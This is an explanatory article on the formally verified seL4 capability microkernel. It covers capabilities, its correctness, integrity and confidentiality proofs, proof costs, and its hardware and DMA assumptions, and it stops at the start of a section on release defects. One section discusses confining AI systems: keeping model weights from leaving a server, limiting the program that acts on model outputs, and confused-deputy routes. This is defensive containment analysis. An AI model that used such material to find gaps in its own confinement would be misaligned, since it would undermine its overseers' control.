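# Verified capability kernels such as seL4 as a foundation for constraining AI

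## Capabilities, microkernels and what it means to confine a program

A verified capability kernel is a small operating-system core that grants access through unforgeable tokens called capabilities. Its developers have mathematically proved that its code matches a written specification. The best-known example is seL4. A Sydney research group now named Trustworthy Systems developed it and completed the first proof in 2009. Since 2014, people concerned about AI risks have proposed such kernels as a base for confining AI systems, or for hardening the computers that AI systems might attack.

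### Kernels and microkernels

A processor runs code either in kernel mode, which gives it direct control of all memory and every device, or in user mode, where it can use the hardware only as the operating system permits. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in kernel mode, and it controls every other program's access to memory, processor time and devices. It separates programs by recording in tables which memory each may use, and the processor checks these tables at every access. An attacker who exploits a kernel bug to run code in kernel mode can rewrite the tables and so defeat every boundary that relies on them, including user accounts, containers and browser sandboxes. Klein and colleagues (2010) state in *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* that any single bug in a kernel can potentially cause arbitrary damage.

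Mainstream kernels give an attacker a lot of code to search for bugs. Heiser, whose group built seL4, puts the Linux kernel at about 20 million lines in *The seL4 Microkernel* (2025) and cites a 2025 count of 40 million in *seL4* (2026). The later article also quotes a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which would mean 40,000 to 120,000 bugs in Linux. That figure is crude, because much of the source is drivers for hardware that a given machine lacks, and most bugs are of no use to an attacker. But one exploitable bug is enough, and public vulnerability lists show about ten critical exploits a year for Linux.

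A microkernel keeps in kernel mode only the few basic mechanisms that cannot work in user mode. In seL4, these are a way for one program to call another, a signalling mechanism, memory spaces, threads (running sequences of instructions), control over processor time, and interrupt handling. They come to some 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. File systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary unprivileged programs, so an attacker who takes over the network software does not thereby control the whole machine. Heiser reports an estimate of the benefit by his own group, which builds microkernels and so is not a neutral judge. The group estimates that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of known critical Linux compromises and reduced another 55% below critical, leaving about one in six still critical.

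A microkernel shrinks the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software whose failure could break a system's security. Klein and colleagues are explicit that this base still includes the user-level program that decides who gets which memory, even though that decision has moved out of the kernel. A small kernel can still have bugs. At one to three per thousand lines, ten thousand lines would hold ten to thirty, and Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on microkernels. The small size matters because the effort of proving code correct grows roughly with the square of the size of its specification, which puts ten thousand lines within reach but not tens of millions.

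The drawback is that seL4 does almost nothing useful on its own. It has no file system and no drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Developers write the missing services, port them from elsewhere, or run a complete Linux inside a virtual machine, which seL4 confines like any other program.

### Capabilities and access lists

Linux and Windows grant access based on who is running the program. Each file has permissions for its owner, a group and everyone else, and a program normally gets all the permissions of the user who starts it. An untrusted program downloaded to convert one document can therefore read the user's other documents too. Containers and similar mechanisms can limit a program's access, but they are additions to a scheme that assigns permissions to users rather than to individual programs.

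A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and grants the right to use it in specified ways. In a capability system, a user gives a document converter one capability to read the document and another to write the result, and the converter can access nothing else. This follows the principle of least authority, which gives a program only the access its current task needs.

Capabilities also deal with a subtler failure, the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Heiser gives the example of a compiler that has special permission to write to a system log. A malicious user asks the compiler to put its output in the system's password file. The user has no right to write to that file, but the compiler does, and the operating system checks only the compiler's permissions, so the write succeeds. A capability both names an object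 and grants a right to it, so the user would have to supply a capability for the output file and would have none for the password file.

A program also cannot tell from a token what object it refers to. A system designer can give the program what looks like a capability to a file but actually leads to a monitor, which examines each request before passing it on to the real file.

The idea of capabilities goes back to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. Trustworthy Systems names the Cambridge CAP computer and two earlier operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, as the inspiration for seL4's version. Heiser (2016) dates KeyKOS to 1985 and EROS to 1999 in lecture slides.

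### How seL4 handles capabilities

Programs on seL4 never touch a capability directly. The kernel keeps capabilities in tables of numbered slots, called CNodes, and a program refers to a capability by its slot number. A slot may hold a capability to another table, so the tables can form a tree, and everything reachable from a program's root table is its capability space. Programs cannot forge capabilities because the kernel looks up any slot number a program supplies in that program's own tables, and finds either a capability already placed there or nothing. According to the *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026), the only system call that needs no capability is the one a thread uses to give up the rest of its turn on the processor. *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel* (Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, 2008) describes threads as having no authority beyond the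 capabilities they hold.

Programs send each other messages through endpoints. Whichever of the sender and receiver reaches the endpoint first waits for the other, and the kernel then copies the message across. A capability to an endpoint can carry four rights. Read allows receiving and Write allows sending. Grant allows the sender to attach capabilities to a message, while the weaker GrantReply allows it to attach only the capability needed to reply. Whoever copies an endpoint capability for a client can also attach a number to the copy, called a badge. The receiver gets the badge with every message and the client cannot alter it, so a server can always use it to identify the client.

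seL4 also uses capabilities to control memory. At start-up, the kernel reserves the memory it needs and gives the first program that runs, the root task, capabilities to the rest, which is called "untyped" memory. To create a thread, an endpoint or a page of usable memory, a program must convert untyped memory that it already holds. The kernel therefore cannot run out of memory while serving a program's request, and a hostile program can exhaust only its own share. Reusch, Hille and colleagues (2026) note in their lecture slides, *seL4*, that this design complicates the programs that run on top of the kernel and increases memory fragmentation.

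A holder can copy a capability, or "mint" a new one with fewer rights. No operation yields more rights than the source capability had; if a program requests more, the kernel silently trims the request. The kernel also records which capability came from which in the capability derivation tree. Revoking a capability deletes everything derived from it, in every program's tables, but leaves the capability itself in place. Revoking a capability to untyped memory also destroys the objects made from that memory. A supervisor that keeps the necessary capabilities can therefore remove an entire subsystem without its cooperation.

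All authority in an seL4 system starts with the root task. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4*, this program sets up the others and grants them their rights. If it grants too many, the kernel will still enforce the rights as granted.

### Two programs and one endpoint

Suppose the root task has given program A a capability to an endpoint with Write and Grant rights, and program B a capability to the same endpoint with only Read. A also holds the original capability to a page of memory containing a document. Otherwise, each program has only some working memory and control of its own tables.

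At this stage B can receive A's messages. If B tries to send, the kernel does not deliver the message, and on a plain send B gets no error. If A tries to receive, the kernel raises a fault. B cannot read the document and has no way to refer to it, because the slot number that leads to the page in A's tables leads to an empty slot or something unrelated in B's.

To let B read the document but not change it, A mints a second capability to the page with only the Read right, puts its slot number in the message buffer and sends the message. The kernel checks that A's endpoint capability carries Write and Grant, then copies the page capability into a slot that B has set aside for it. Without Grant, the kernel would have delivered only the text of the message. A keeps its own copy. When A later revokes its original page capability, the kernel deletes B's copy.

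| Action | Before the transfer | After the transfer | After A revokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends, B receives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B sends, A receives | No | No | No |
| A reads and changes the document | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B reads the document | No | Yes | No |
| B changes the document | No | No | No |
| B passes the page to a third program | No | No | No |

A can revoke B's capability only because A holds the original. If the root task had kept the original and given A a copy, B's capability would sit beside A's in the derivation tree, not beneath it, and only the root task could revoke it. Revocation also does not erase any text that B has already copied into its working memory. The endpoint is not perfectly one-way, because A's send waits until B is ready, so B can slowly signal to A by choosing when to receive.

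### Proof and testing

Everything in the table depends on the kernel's code applying the rules every time, and testing cannot establish that. Klein and colleagues give the example of a short C program that divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests, x = 4 with y = 2 and x = 8 with y = 16, execute every line and take both branches without error. The program still divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, and when x = −1 and y = 0. A human tester would spot this, but two 32-bit integers already allow about 18 billion billion combinations, and a kernel has far more possible states than that.

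A proof covers all inputs, including attacks that a tester might not think of. In a machine-checked proof, people write the argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step against the axioms of a logic. The seL4 team used a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL. They described the kernel's intended behaviour in logic, translated the C code into the same logic, and proved that the code can do only what the description allows. The proof assumes nothing about the programs running above the kernel, so it holds even if they are buggy or malicious.

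The seL4 team wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C, and the part of the proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. While proving the C code against a detailed design, they found 160 bugs, of which testing, early use and automated code analysis had caught only 16. Most were typos or misreadings of the design, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The code was new, so the ratio of 16 to 160 probably does not carry over to software that has been in use for decades.

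The proof assistant rejects any step that does not follow, so an invalid proof could pass only through a bug in the small part of the assistant that does the checking. Klein and colleagues consider a harmful bug of this kind extremely unlikely, and estimate that an independent checker would need only a few hundred lines of code. The more serious doubts are whether the specification captures what people wanted and whether the processor behaves as the proof assumes, neither of which a proof assistant can check.

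### Which part of an AI system to confine

"Confining an AI" can mean at least three different things, because a working AI system consists of several programs that need different access.

One program to confine is the server that holds the model. A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a server must load to compute outputs from inputs. The server needs memory, usually specialised chips for the arithmetic, and a channel for questions and answers. The main fear is that the weights will leave the machine. A capability kernel could deny the server every route out except the answer channel, but it could not check what the answers contain.

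Least authority is hardest to apply to the program that turns the model's outputs into actions. When the model outputs a request to send an email, this program sends it, so it holds the passwords and network connections. Removing that access would stop the assistant from doing its job, since it cannot answer mail without access to the mailbox. A kernel can restrict the program to one mailbox and keep it out of the payroll, but it cannot distinguish a sensible email from a damaging one.

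Code that the model writes and the system runs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet, is the easiest of the three to confine. Much like the downloaded converter, it is an untrusted program that needs one input and one output, and a supervisor can reclaim its memory when it finishes.

Confining one of these AI components does not confine the others. Model-written code that can only write to its output file can still put a request there. If the program that acts for the model reads the file and carries out the request with its own, wider authority, that program becomes a confused deputy.

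## What the seL4 proofs establish

Researchers have proved a series of narrow theorems about seL4, rather than a single theorem that it is secure. Klein and colleagues (2010) point out that such a theorem would first need a formal definition of "secure", which depends on the application. In 2009, researchers proved that the kernel's C code does only what a written specification allows. Later they proved that this specification limits what programs can change and learn, that the compiled machine code matches the C, and that a start-up program can hand out capabilities according to a written plan. The later theorems mostly build on the earlier ones, and the security theorems add conditions on how the system is set up.

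### Functional correctness

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the kernel at several levels of detail. The abstract specification, at the top, is about 4,900 lines of logic that define what every system call does but not how the kernel does it. The executable specification, below it, adds the data structures and algorithms. The developers wrote it as a working prototype in Haskell, and a tool translated the prototype into the proof assistant's language. The C code is the lowest level, and the developers wrote it by hand for speed.

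Scheduling shows how the levels differ. In the abstract specification, the scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread. The executable specification narrows the choice with a simple priority rule, and threads of equal priority take turns. The C code implements that rule with pointers and arrays. Similarly, the capability derivation tree is a tree in the abstract specification and a doubly linked list in the executable one.

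The theorem that connects two levels is called refinement. Treat each level as a machine that moves from state to state, and let Exec(M, s, e) be the set of observable states that machine M can reach from state s through a sequence of events e. Machine C refines machine A if

Exec(C, s, e) ⊆ Exec(A, s, e) for every s and every e.

The seL4 team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract specification, and that the C code refines the executable specification. Refinement means that the behaviours programs can observe in one are a subset of those the other allows. The C code therefore also refines the abstract specification, so it never does anything visible to programs that the abstract specification does not allow.

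A run of the kernel can go on indefinitely, so the team reduced the problem to single steps. They defined a relation R that pairs each concrete state with the abstract states it can represent. They proved that if R pairs σ with s, and the concrete machine can step from s to s′, the abstract machine can step from σ to some σ′ that R pairs with s′. If this holds for every kind of step, and the machines start in paired states, the abstract machine can match the concrete one through a run of any length.

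The original seL4 proof covers steps taken by user programs as well as by the kernel. It allows a program to change the memory it can access in any way and then call the kernel with any arguments, so the theorem holds whatever user programs do.

Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that hold at every step. Brecknell (2022), in *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*, describes the invariant proofs as evidence that the specification is internally consistent. The team proved about 80 invariants on the executable specification. Some are simple: no two kernel objects overlap in memory, back-pointers in lists lead to the right nodes, and the idle thread is always idle. Others concern the records used to revoke capabilities. Every live object in memory has a capability covering it in the correct place in the derivation tree, and the object and that capability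 together hold enough information to find every reference to the object. The kernel can therefore check that a region of memory is safe to reuse by comparing a few pointers, without searching the whole system.

The proof has to show that every function in the kernel preserves an invariant about even one list, because any stray pointer could corrupt the list. To simplify the proof, the designers made most system calls check all their arguments before changing anything, and then carry out an operation that cannot fail, so the kernel never has to undo half-finished work. The kernel also runs with interrupts off, except at a few points where it checks for a waiting interrupt and can stop cleanly.

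If the proof's assumptions about hardware and unverified code hold, functional correctness rules out these kinds of bug in the verified C code:

- buffer overflows, and attacks that inject code into the kernel
- use of null pointers, or of pointers to the wrong type of data
- memory leaks, and freeing memory that is still in use
- division by zero, arithmetic overflow errors and other undefined behaviour in C
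- system calls that never return
- crashes caused by malformed arguments from a program

These guarantees cover the kernel only. A device driver can still hang, and an application can still overflow its own buffers.

The proof also covers the "fastpath", an optimisation seL4 has because programs send each other messages so often. Its 287 lines of C handle the most common kind of message quickly and pass every other case to the normal code. The team proved that the fastpath gives the same results as the normal path, even though it reorders many operations. For instance, the fastpath looks up the capability for the next message before it has finished replying to the last one, so they proved that replying cannot affect that lookup.

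Functional correctness doesn't guarantee that the specified behavior is desirable. If the specification gave every program access to all memory, a C program that did so would pass. Before the integrity proof began, the researchers found a small number of access-control violations in seL4's specification. These were connected with rights that made little sense, such as a read-only capability to a thread, and the researchers removed those rights.

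### Integrity

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves that a program can change only what its authority allows. A running system may hold hundreds of thousands of capabilities, too many to reason about one by one, so the paper states the theorem in terms of a simpler policy, which is a graph. Each node is a label, such as "mail server", that covers all the threads, memory and kernel objects of one component. Each arrow is a kind of authority that one label has over another: Send, Receive, Grant, Reset, Read, Write or Everything, which means complete control.

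Let p be a policy together with the label of the program now running, which the researchers call the subject. Write refined(p, s) if all the authority present in state s, once grouped by label, appears in p, and if p also meets some conditions given below. Write integrity(p, s, s′) if every difference between s and s′ is a change that p lets the subject make. If s also satisfies the kernel's invariants, and a kernel call takes the system from s to s′, then

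refined(p, s) ⟹ integrity(p, s, s′) and refined(p, s′).

The integrity half of the theorem limits what the call can change. The other half, authority confinement, means that authority after the call still lies within the policy, so the theorem applies again to the next call. Integrity is also transitive, so if the changes from s₀ to s₁ and from s₁ to s₂ are allowed, the overall change from s₀ to s₂ is too. Together these facts extend the limit to any number of calls. The proofs also include a version for a set of subjects, which covers several programs taking turns.

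The authority in a state includes more than capabilities. A thread that has started but not finished sending a message counts as having authority to send it, because the kernel does not check the capability again when it delivers the message. Page tables also count as authority, since they already give a program access to memory.

The policy must meet four conditions for the subject:

- The subject has Everything authority over its own label and no other.
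- The subject has every kind of authority over itself.
- If one label can Grant through an endpoint and another can Receive there, each has Everything authority over the other.
- If an interrupt can send a message somewhere, the subject may send there too, because the interrupt may arrive while the subject is running and the proof attributes the message to it.

The Grant condition is the most restrictive. Combined with the rule about Everything, it requires a subject to share a label with any program with which it can exchange capabilities through an endpoint, and the theorem sets no limits within a label. In the earlier example, program A could pass program B a capability to a page, so under these conditions they count as one component. Functional correctness still guarantees that the kernel handles each of their calls as specified, but the integrity theorem does not protect them from each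 other.

Some components need more authority than the conditions allow. Sewell and colleagues use the example of a device that connects a terminal to one of two classified networks at a time. The router that carries the traffic is a complete copy of Linux. Whenever the device changes networks, a small manager program destroys the router and starts a fresh one, which requires access to both networks. The integrity theorem limits the router, despite its millions of lines of unverified code, but it does not limit the manager, so someone has to verify the manager's code.

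### A hostile program with two capabilities

Suppose an attacker controls a program H. H has its own thread, memory and capability tables, and two capabilities to objects outside these. One is a send-only capability to an endpoint E, where a mail server M receives requests. The other is a read-only capability to a page of memory P, which M can write. Another program, V, holds a secret key and has no connection to H, E or P. For simplicity, assume that the kernel delivers no device interrupts to any program.

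In the policy, H has Send and Reset authority over E, and Read authority over P. Reset appears because every endpoint capability carries it, even one with no other rights. No program has Grant authority over another's endpoint, and H has complete control of nothing but itself, so the policy meets the conditions for H. The theorem then limits what H can change while it runs, including through any kernel call:

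| Item | What H can change |
|---|---|
| H's own memory, threads and capabilities | Anything |
| The queue of threads waiting at E | H can join it, or reset the endpoint and remove a waiting thread |
| M's registers and message buffer | Only by delivering a message while M is waiting at E to receive one |
| The rest of M's memory, and M's capabilities | Nothing |
| Page P | Nothing |
| V's memory, registers and capabilities | Nothing |

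These limits hold no matter which system calls H tries, with what arguments, or in what order. Authority confinement also prevents H from turning its read-only capability into one that allows writing, or from obtaining a capability to V. H can copy its capabilities and create new objects from memory it already owns, but neither adds an arrow to the policy.

The table gives upper limits, because endpoint capabilities can cause a reset only in some circumstances and the theorem does not distinguish those cases. An engineer would have to consult the kernel's specification to find out exactly when H could remove a waiting thread from E.

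H can still cause P to change. If H sends M the message "delete everything on page P" and M obeys, M makes the change with its own authority while M is running. The theorem allows this because M may write to P. Integrity doesn't limit reading either. H can read everything on P and send the text to M in a message. If the designer had added the Grant right to H's endpoint capability, the conditions would place H and M under one label, and the theorem would no longer protect M's memory from H.

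### Confidentiality

In *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) address what information a program can obtain. They assume that an attacker controls every program that runs after start-up and that these programs work together. The attacker also knows all the code and the system's layout, and lacks only the private contents of other parts of the system.

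The proof divides the system into partitions, which seL4's developers also call domains. Each partition has its own programs, memory and kernel objects. The researchers derive a second policy, which lists permitted information flows, from the access policy. They write i ⇝ j if information may flow from partition i to partition j, which is the case if i can affect anything that j can read or learn about through the kernel. In their example, partition 1 can write to a page that partition 2 can only read, and can send notifications to partition 2, so information may flow from 1 to 2 but not from 2 to 1.

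The theorem compares two possible histories. Write s ~j t if everything that partition j can observe is the same in states s and t, and s ~Sched t if the scheduler's private data are the same. Let sources(n, s, j) be the set of partitions that may pass information to j, directly or through others, during the next n steps from s. For all reachable states s and t, every partition j and every n, the theorem is:

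if s ~Sched t, and s ~i t for every i in sources(n, s, j), then s′ ~j t′,

where s′ and t′ are any states the system can reach after n steps from s and t. In other words, if one changes a secret that j has no permission to learn and runs the system again, j sees no difference. Properties of this kind go by the name of noninterference, and the researchers call this version nonleakage.

"seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement" proves, one execution step at a time, that information flows between partitions only where the policy allows it. If partition i is running and may not send information to partition j, the integrity theorem guarantees that i's step leaves j's state unchanged, so no information reaches j. If i may send to j, the proof must show that j's new state depends only on data that may flow to j. Most of the work went into this second case. For example,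 when a program sends a notification to another partition, the kernel has to read the endpoint's state, and the proof shows that nothing the sender can see afterwards depends on that state.

The theorem assumes four conditions when the system starts. The kernel's invariants must hold. The access policy must match the actual capabilities and be well formed for every program. The timer must be the only source of interrupts, so device drivers have to check their devices repeatedly instead of waiting for an interrupt. Every capability that crosses a partition boundary must have a spare copy in a table that no program can reach.

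The proof showed the need for the last condition by exposing a channel the researchers had not explicitly considered before. seL4 destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability to it, so a program that deletes its own capability can learn whether another partition still holds one. Keeping a spare copy that nobody can delete prevents this leak, but it also means that nobody can take down a communication channel between partitions.

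Partitions cannot pass capabilities to each other. Ordinary endpoints between them count as two-way channels because the sender and receiver wait for each other. For one-way communication, a designer has to use shared memory and notifications that never make the sender wait.

Refinement caused a further difficulty because a specification may allow several outcomes and leave the choice to the code, as with "pick any ready thread". Code that based this choice on a secret would still refine the specification but leak the secret. The researchers therefore had to make the specification exact enough to remove every such choice that a program could observe, and then repair the earlier proofs to match. The confidentiality theorem then carried over to the C code.

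The theorem covers leaks through memory, registers and the kernel's own data, but not through the timing of shared hardware. It also allows every partition to observe the schedule and the passage of time.

Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends and maintains the seL4 proofs, announced in August that it had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft describes the main obstacle in a talk abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026). On these processors, the registers for virtual machines and for floating-point arithmetic can keep one program's data after the kernel has switched to another, so the team needed new proof techniques.

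### The schedule between domains

A scheduler that gives one domain more processor time whenever another is idle can leak information, because the first domain can tell when the other has work to do. Murray and colleagues therefore added a scheduler that gives each domain turns of fixed length in a fixed order. Within its turn, a domain's threads compete by priority as usual. If none of them is ready, the idle thread runs until the turn ends, so no other domain gets the spare time.

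For years developers had to compile this schedule into the kernel, and it could not change while the system ran. A domain that needed a long turn to start a virtual machine kept that long turn afterwards, which made every other domain slower to respond. On 1 June 2026 Proofcraft announced a verified replacement, available in seL4 version 15.0.0, that lets a system load schedules while it is running. A system can now use long turns during start-up and shorter ones in normal operation, and developers can set a schedule at start-up without building a new kernel.

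The new scheduler still does not share out time according to demand. Someone has to write each schedule in advance, and unused time within a turn is still lost.

### Availability

Availability means that a program cannot deny others the memory and processor time they are entitled to. Klein and colleagues (2014) derive availability from integrity and confidentiality, which together isolate components from each other, and do not prove it as a separate theorem.

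The confidentiality formula shows how this works for memory. Take two partitions, i and j, with no permitted flow from i to j, even through others. Let s be a state in which i has used up all its memory, and t a state that differs only in that i has used none. Neither the scheduler nor anything that can influence j differs between them, so

s ~j t and s ~Sched t ⟹ s′ ~j t′.

Any request j makes to the kernel has the same result in both cases. Partition i therefore cannot make j's requests fail by using up memory. This depends on seL4's rule that every kernel object a program requests must come from memory the program already holds.

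The formula counts steps, not seconds, so it cannot show how soon j gets its turn. A program can make a system call just before its turn ends, and the kernel may finish part of the call before it switches domains. To bound this delay, researchers calculated the longest time that each kernel operation can take. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* gives this result for the kernel's machine code on one processor, the ARM11. A separate analysis tool produced the result using its own model of the hardware, so it is a different kind of evidence from the machine-checked theorems. Availability also does not protect a server that accepts requests from a hostile client. In the example above, H may send to M any number of times, and M has to control how much of its time it spends on H.

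### From C code to machine code

Before a processor can run a C program, a compiler translates the C into machine instructions and a linker combines the pieces into one file. The 2009 proof assumed that both worked correctly, and that its logical model of C agreed with the compiler's interpretation of the language.

Klein and colleagues (2014) first tried compiling the verified kernel with CompCert, a C compiler that has its own proof of correctness. The kernel initially crashed because the linker scripts relied on behavior of the previous compiler that the C standard does not guarantee. That was easy to fix, but there was a subtler mismatch between the team's model of C and CompCert's proof. Kernel programmers deliberately break some rules of the C standard, for instance by turning integers into memory addresses. The team's model permits this, but CompCert's proof, as they understood it,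 covers only programs that follow the standard strictly.

They therefore left the compiler unverified and checked its output. The check starts from the compiled kernel file, which the proof assistant HOL4 reads as a string of numbers. A detailed model of the ARM processor, which Cambridge researchers had tested extensively against real chips, defines what those numbers mean as instructions. A tool then derives a logical description of what the instructions for each C function do, with a proof that the description is correct. Automatic provers, including Z3, compare this description with one derived from the C code and try to show that the machine code does only what the C allows.

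If this succeeds for every function, the machine code, M_B, refines the C code, and the chain becomes:

M_B refines M_C, M_C refines M_E, and M_E refines M_A.

A compiler bug that changed the kernel's behaviour would make the check fail. The result covers only moderate levels of compiler optimisation, because heavily optimised machine code is harder to match with its source, according to Trustworthy Systems' archived explanation, *The Proof*. The check also relies on several tools, so the combined result is not one theorem inside Isabelle/HOL, as Klein and colleagues (2014) acknowledge, though the results still fit together logically. The check exists for only some of the processors that seL4 runs on.

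### From a written layout to a running system

The security theorems start from a state in which the capabilities already match the policy. The root task has to create that state, and in a partitioned system it then destroys itself. If it mistakenly gave a component a writable capability to a page the component should not modify, the integrity theorem would still be true, but it would apply to an unintended policy that permits the write. The seL4 whitepaper claims the security properties only for "a correctly configured seL4-based system".

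Developers can write the intended layout in capDL (capability distribution language). A capDL description lists the system's capabilities in enough detail to build the system from it. The language has a text form for people and a formal version for the proof assistant. For the example above, the description would show H with a send-only capability to E, a read-only capability to P, and otherwise only capabilities to its own objects. A reviewer could check those entries without reading any of H's code.

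An automatic initialiser takes the description and sets up the system to match. Klein and colleagues (2014) report a proof of this initialisation, completed in 2013, and a formal connection between capDL descriptions and the policies that the security theorems use. Let d be the description, s₀ the state after initialisation and p a policy that meets the conditions. In outline, the argument runs:

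s₀ matches d, and the authority in d lies within p ⟹ refined(p, s₀).

The initialisation proof supplies the starting condition that the integrity theorem needs and the confidentiality theorem's condition on capabilities. The designer still has to choose a sensible layout. The proof covers the user-level program that distributes capabilities, but not the kernel's own start-up code, which runs earlier. On 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft had only started this proof in August 2026.

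### What the proofs cost and what they found

The 2009 proof covers about 8,500 lines of C. People wrote 165,000 lines of the proof by hand and spent 11 person-years on seL4 itself. The proof is often summarised as 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, which Heiser calls "quite incorrect" in his blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. Those totals include proofs that software generated automatically and 9 person-years spent on general tools and libraries that other projects can reuse.

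Both sets of numbers come from the original team. The project spent twenty person-years on the proof, including the research needed to make it possible. Eleven person-years is closer to what the same proof would have taken with the tools already in place. Murray and colleagues cite the same 2009 paper for a third figure, about 25 person-years, but do not break it down.

Designing, writing, documenting and testing the kernel took 2.2 person-years by the 2014 count. The 2010 article gives about 30 person-months, including work on the abstract specification. Assuming 220 eight-hour working days a year, development took a little under half an hour per line of C. The seL4-specific proof took another 2.2 hours per line, or about 4 hours including the tools.

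| Proof | Effort | Lines of proof | Resulting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract to executable specification | About 8 person-years | 165,000 by hand, together with the next row | About 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one |
| Executable specification to C | About 3 person-years | See above | 160 bugs found in the C code |
| Fastpath | About 5 person-months | 5,913 | No figure given |
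| Integrity and authority confinement | About 10 person-months | 10,500 | None to the kernel or its specification |
| Confidentiality | About 51 person-months | 27,756 | New domain scheduler, more exact specification, new set-up conditions |

The later security proofs took much less effort because the researchers could prove results about the abstract specification and then use refinement to extend them to the C code. Murray and colleagues estimate that this reduced their effort by a factor of about ten. They spent 51 person-months in total: 2 on the scheduler, 23 on making the specification more exact and 26 on the security proof. The line count covers only the security proof.

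The 160 bugs, of which other methods caught only 16, were all mismatches between the C code and the executable specification. The proof between the two specifications exposed deeper problems and led to about 500 changes. About half of these related to bugs in the design or algorithms, such as missing checks on a program's input or an operation that broke an invariant halfway through. The other half only made the proof easier. The figure of 160 therefore excludes the design errors, but adding all 500 changes to it would overstate the number of bugs.

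Heiser also objects to comparing projects by lines of proof per line of code, which comes to 19 for seL4, 15 for a verified kernel called CertiKOS and about 6 for SeKVM, a verified system for running virtual machines. He gives the example of a function that sorts a list. A specification could require only that the output is in order and has the right length, but a function that ignored its input and returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would meet it. To rule this out, the specification must also require that every number appears in the output as often as in the input, which makes the specification and proof longer without changing the code. Heiser counts 4,900 lines of specification for seL4, 1,400 for CertiKOS and 1,700 for SeKVM. He has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the sorting example is valid regardless of which kernel it favors.

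In 2010 the team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years, or 8 including development of the kernel. The 8 person-year total was twice what a standard cost model predicted for developing such a kernel without a proof. Heiser was less hopeful in a later post, where he wrote that he does not expect anyone to verify a kernel comparable to seL4 with much less effort soon. Almost every part of such a kernel depends on the others, so engineers cannot divide the proof into independent pieces.

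The same interdependence makes later changes laborious. Klein and colleagues (2010) designed and wrote a system call that combined several existing ones in a day, and verified it in less than a person-week. Adding reply capabilities, which let a server answer a caller, changed less than 5% of the code but broke key invariants about how the kernel used capabilities. Repairing the proof took about a person-year.

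## Where the seL4 proofs stop: assumptions, unverified versions and a specification bug

The theorems about seL4 hold only for certain versions of the kernel, and only if certain assumptions about hardware and unproved code are true. An attacker doesn't have to defeat the proved code if the target machine violates one of those assumptions or runs an unproved version. seL4's developers have fixed defects of both kinds, and at least one mistake in the specification.

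### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions. The list mentions the cache, which is fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, and the TLB (translation lookaside buffer), which holds the results of recent lookups in the tables that separate programs.

| Assumption | What an attacker could gain if it is false |
|---|---|
| The processor behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions | Potentially anything. One flipped bit in a capability table could change what a program may access |
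| About 340 lines of hand-written assembly on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct | Access to another program's registers, or a return from a system call with kernel privileges |
| The kernel manages caches and the TLB correctly, and doing so never affects its own behaviour | Continued use of memory that the kernel has taken away, sight of data it has erased, or a crash |
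| About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a consistent starting state | Authority that the proofs' starting state rules out. Someone who can replace the boot image can run a different kernel altogether |
| The developers found every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to work normally | A kernel that reads or writes the wrong memory |
| No device accesses memory directly, or those that do behave properly | The ability to overwrite the kernel |
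| The hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow | Secrets, through timing and similar effects |

The fifth and least obvious assumption is that the team found every condition needed to keep the kernel's own memory accesses normal, since these also go through address translation. The proof fully covers the tables that separate programs from each other. For the kernel's own accesses, the team worked out the conditions by hand and then proved that the kernel meets them. The proof assistant cannot detect a condition the team missed.

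The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that the last assumption is false, but it matters only to the confidentiality theorem.

The assembly and boot code total about 1,500 lines, few enough for people to review closely, and the Foundation reports that they have done so. But manual review is weaker evidence than proof, and the code's small size does not limit the damage one mistake in it could do.

### Devices that access memory directly

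A network card or disk controller can usually use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without going through the processor. A network card's driver writes a memory address into the card's control registers, and the card copies incoming data to that address. seL4's tables restrict only what programs do through the processor, so they do not stop the card. An attacker who takes over the driver can give the card an address inside the kernel and make it overwrite the kernel's code or capability tables.

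Unrestricted DMA undermines much of the benefit of moving drivers out of the kernel. If a network driver has capabilities only to its own buffers and the card's registers, the integrity theorem allows it to change almost nothing else. But if the card has unrestricted DMA, the driver can use the card to write to all of memory.

The Foundation says the driver of any DMA device must be formally verified for the kernel's proof to still apply. On some processors, a driver without DMA can also halt the whole system by writing to a read-only device register, so it too needs verification, or a small verified component that checks its writes.

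Many machines have an IOMMU, called an SMMU on Arm, which limits the memory each device can reach. seL4 can use one on some boards, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the proved versions takes it into account. An IOMMU is still well worth having, but its protection depends on the unproved kernel code that sets it up. In an archived version of the list, Trustworthy Systems mentioned work to remove the DMA assumption with Arm's SMMU, but the assumption remains.

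### Defects in proved configurations

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 22 July, describes two defects that affected proved configurations.

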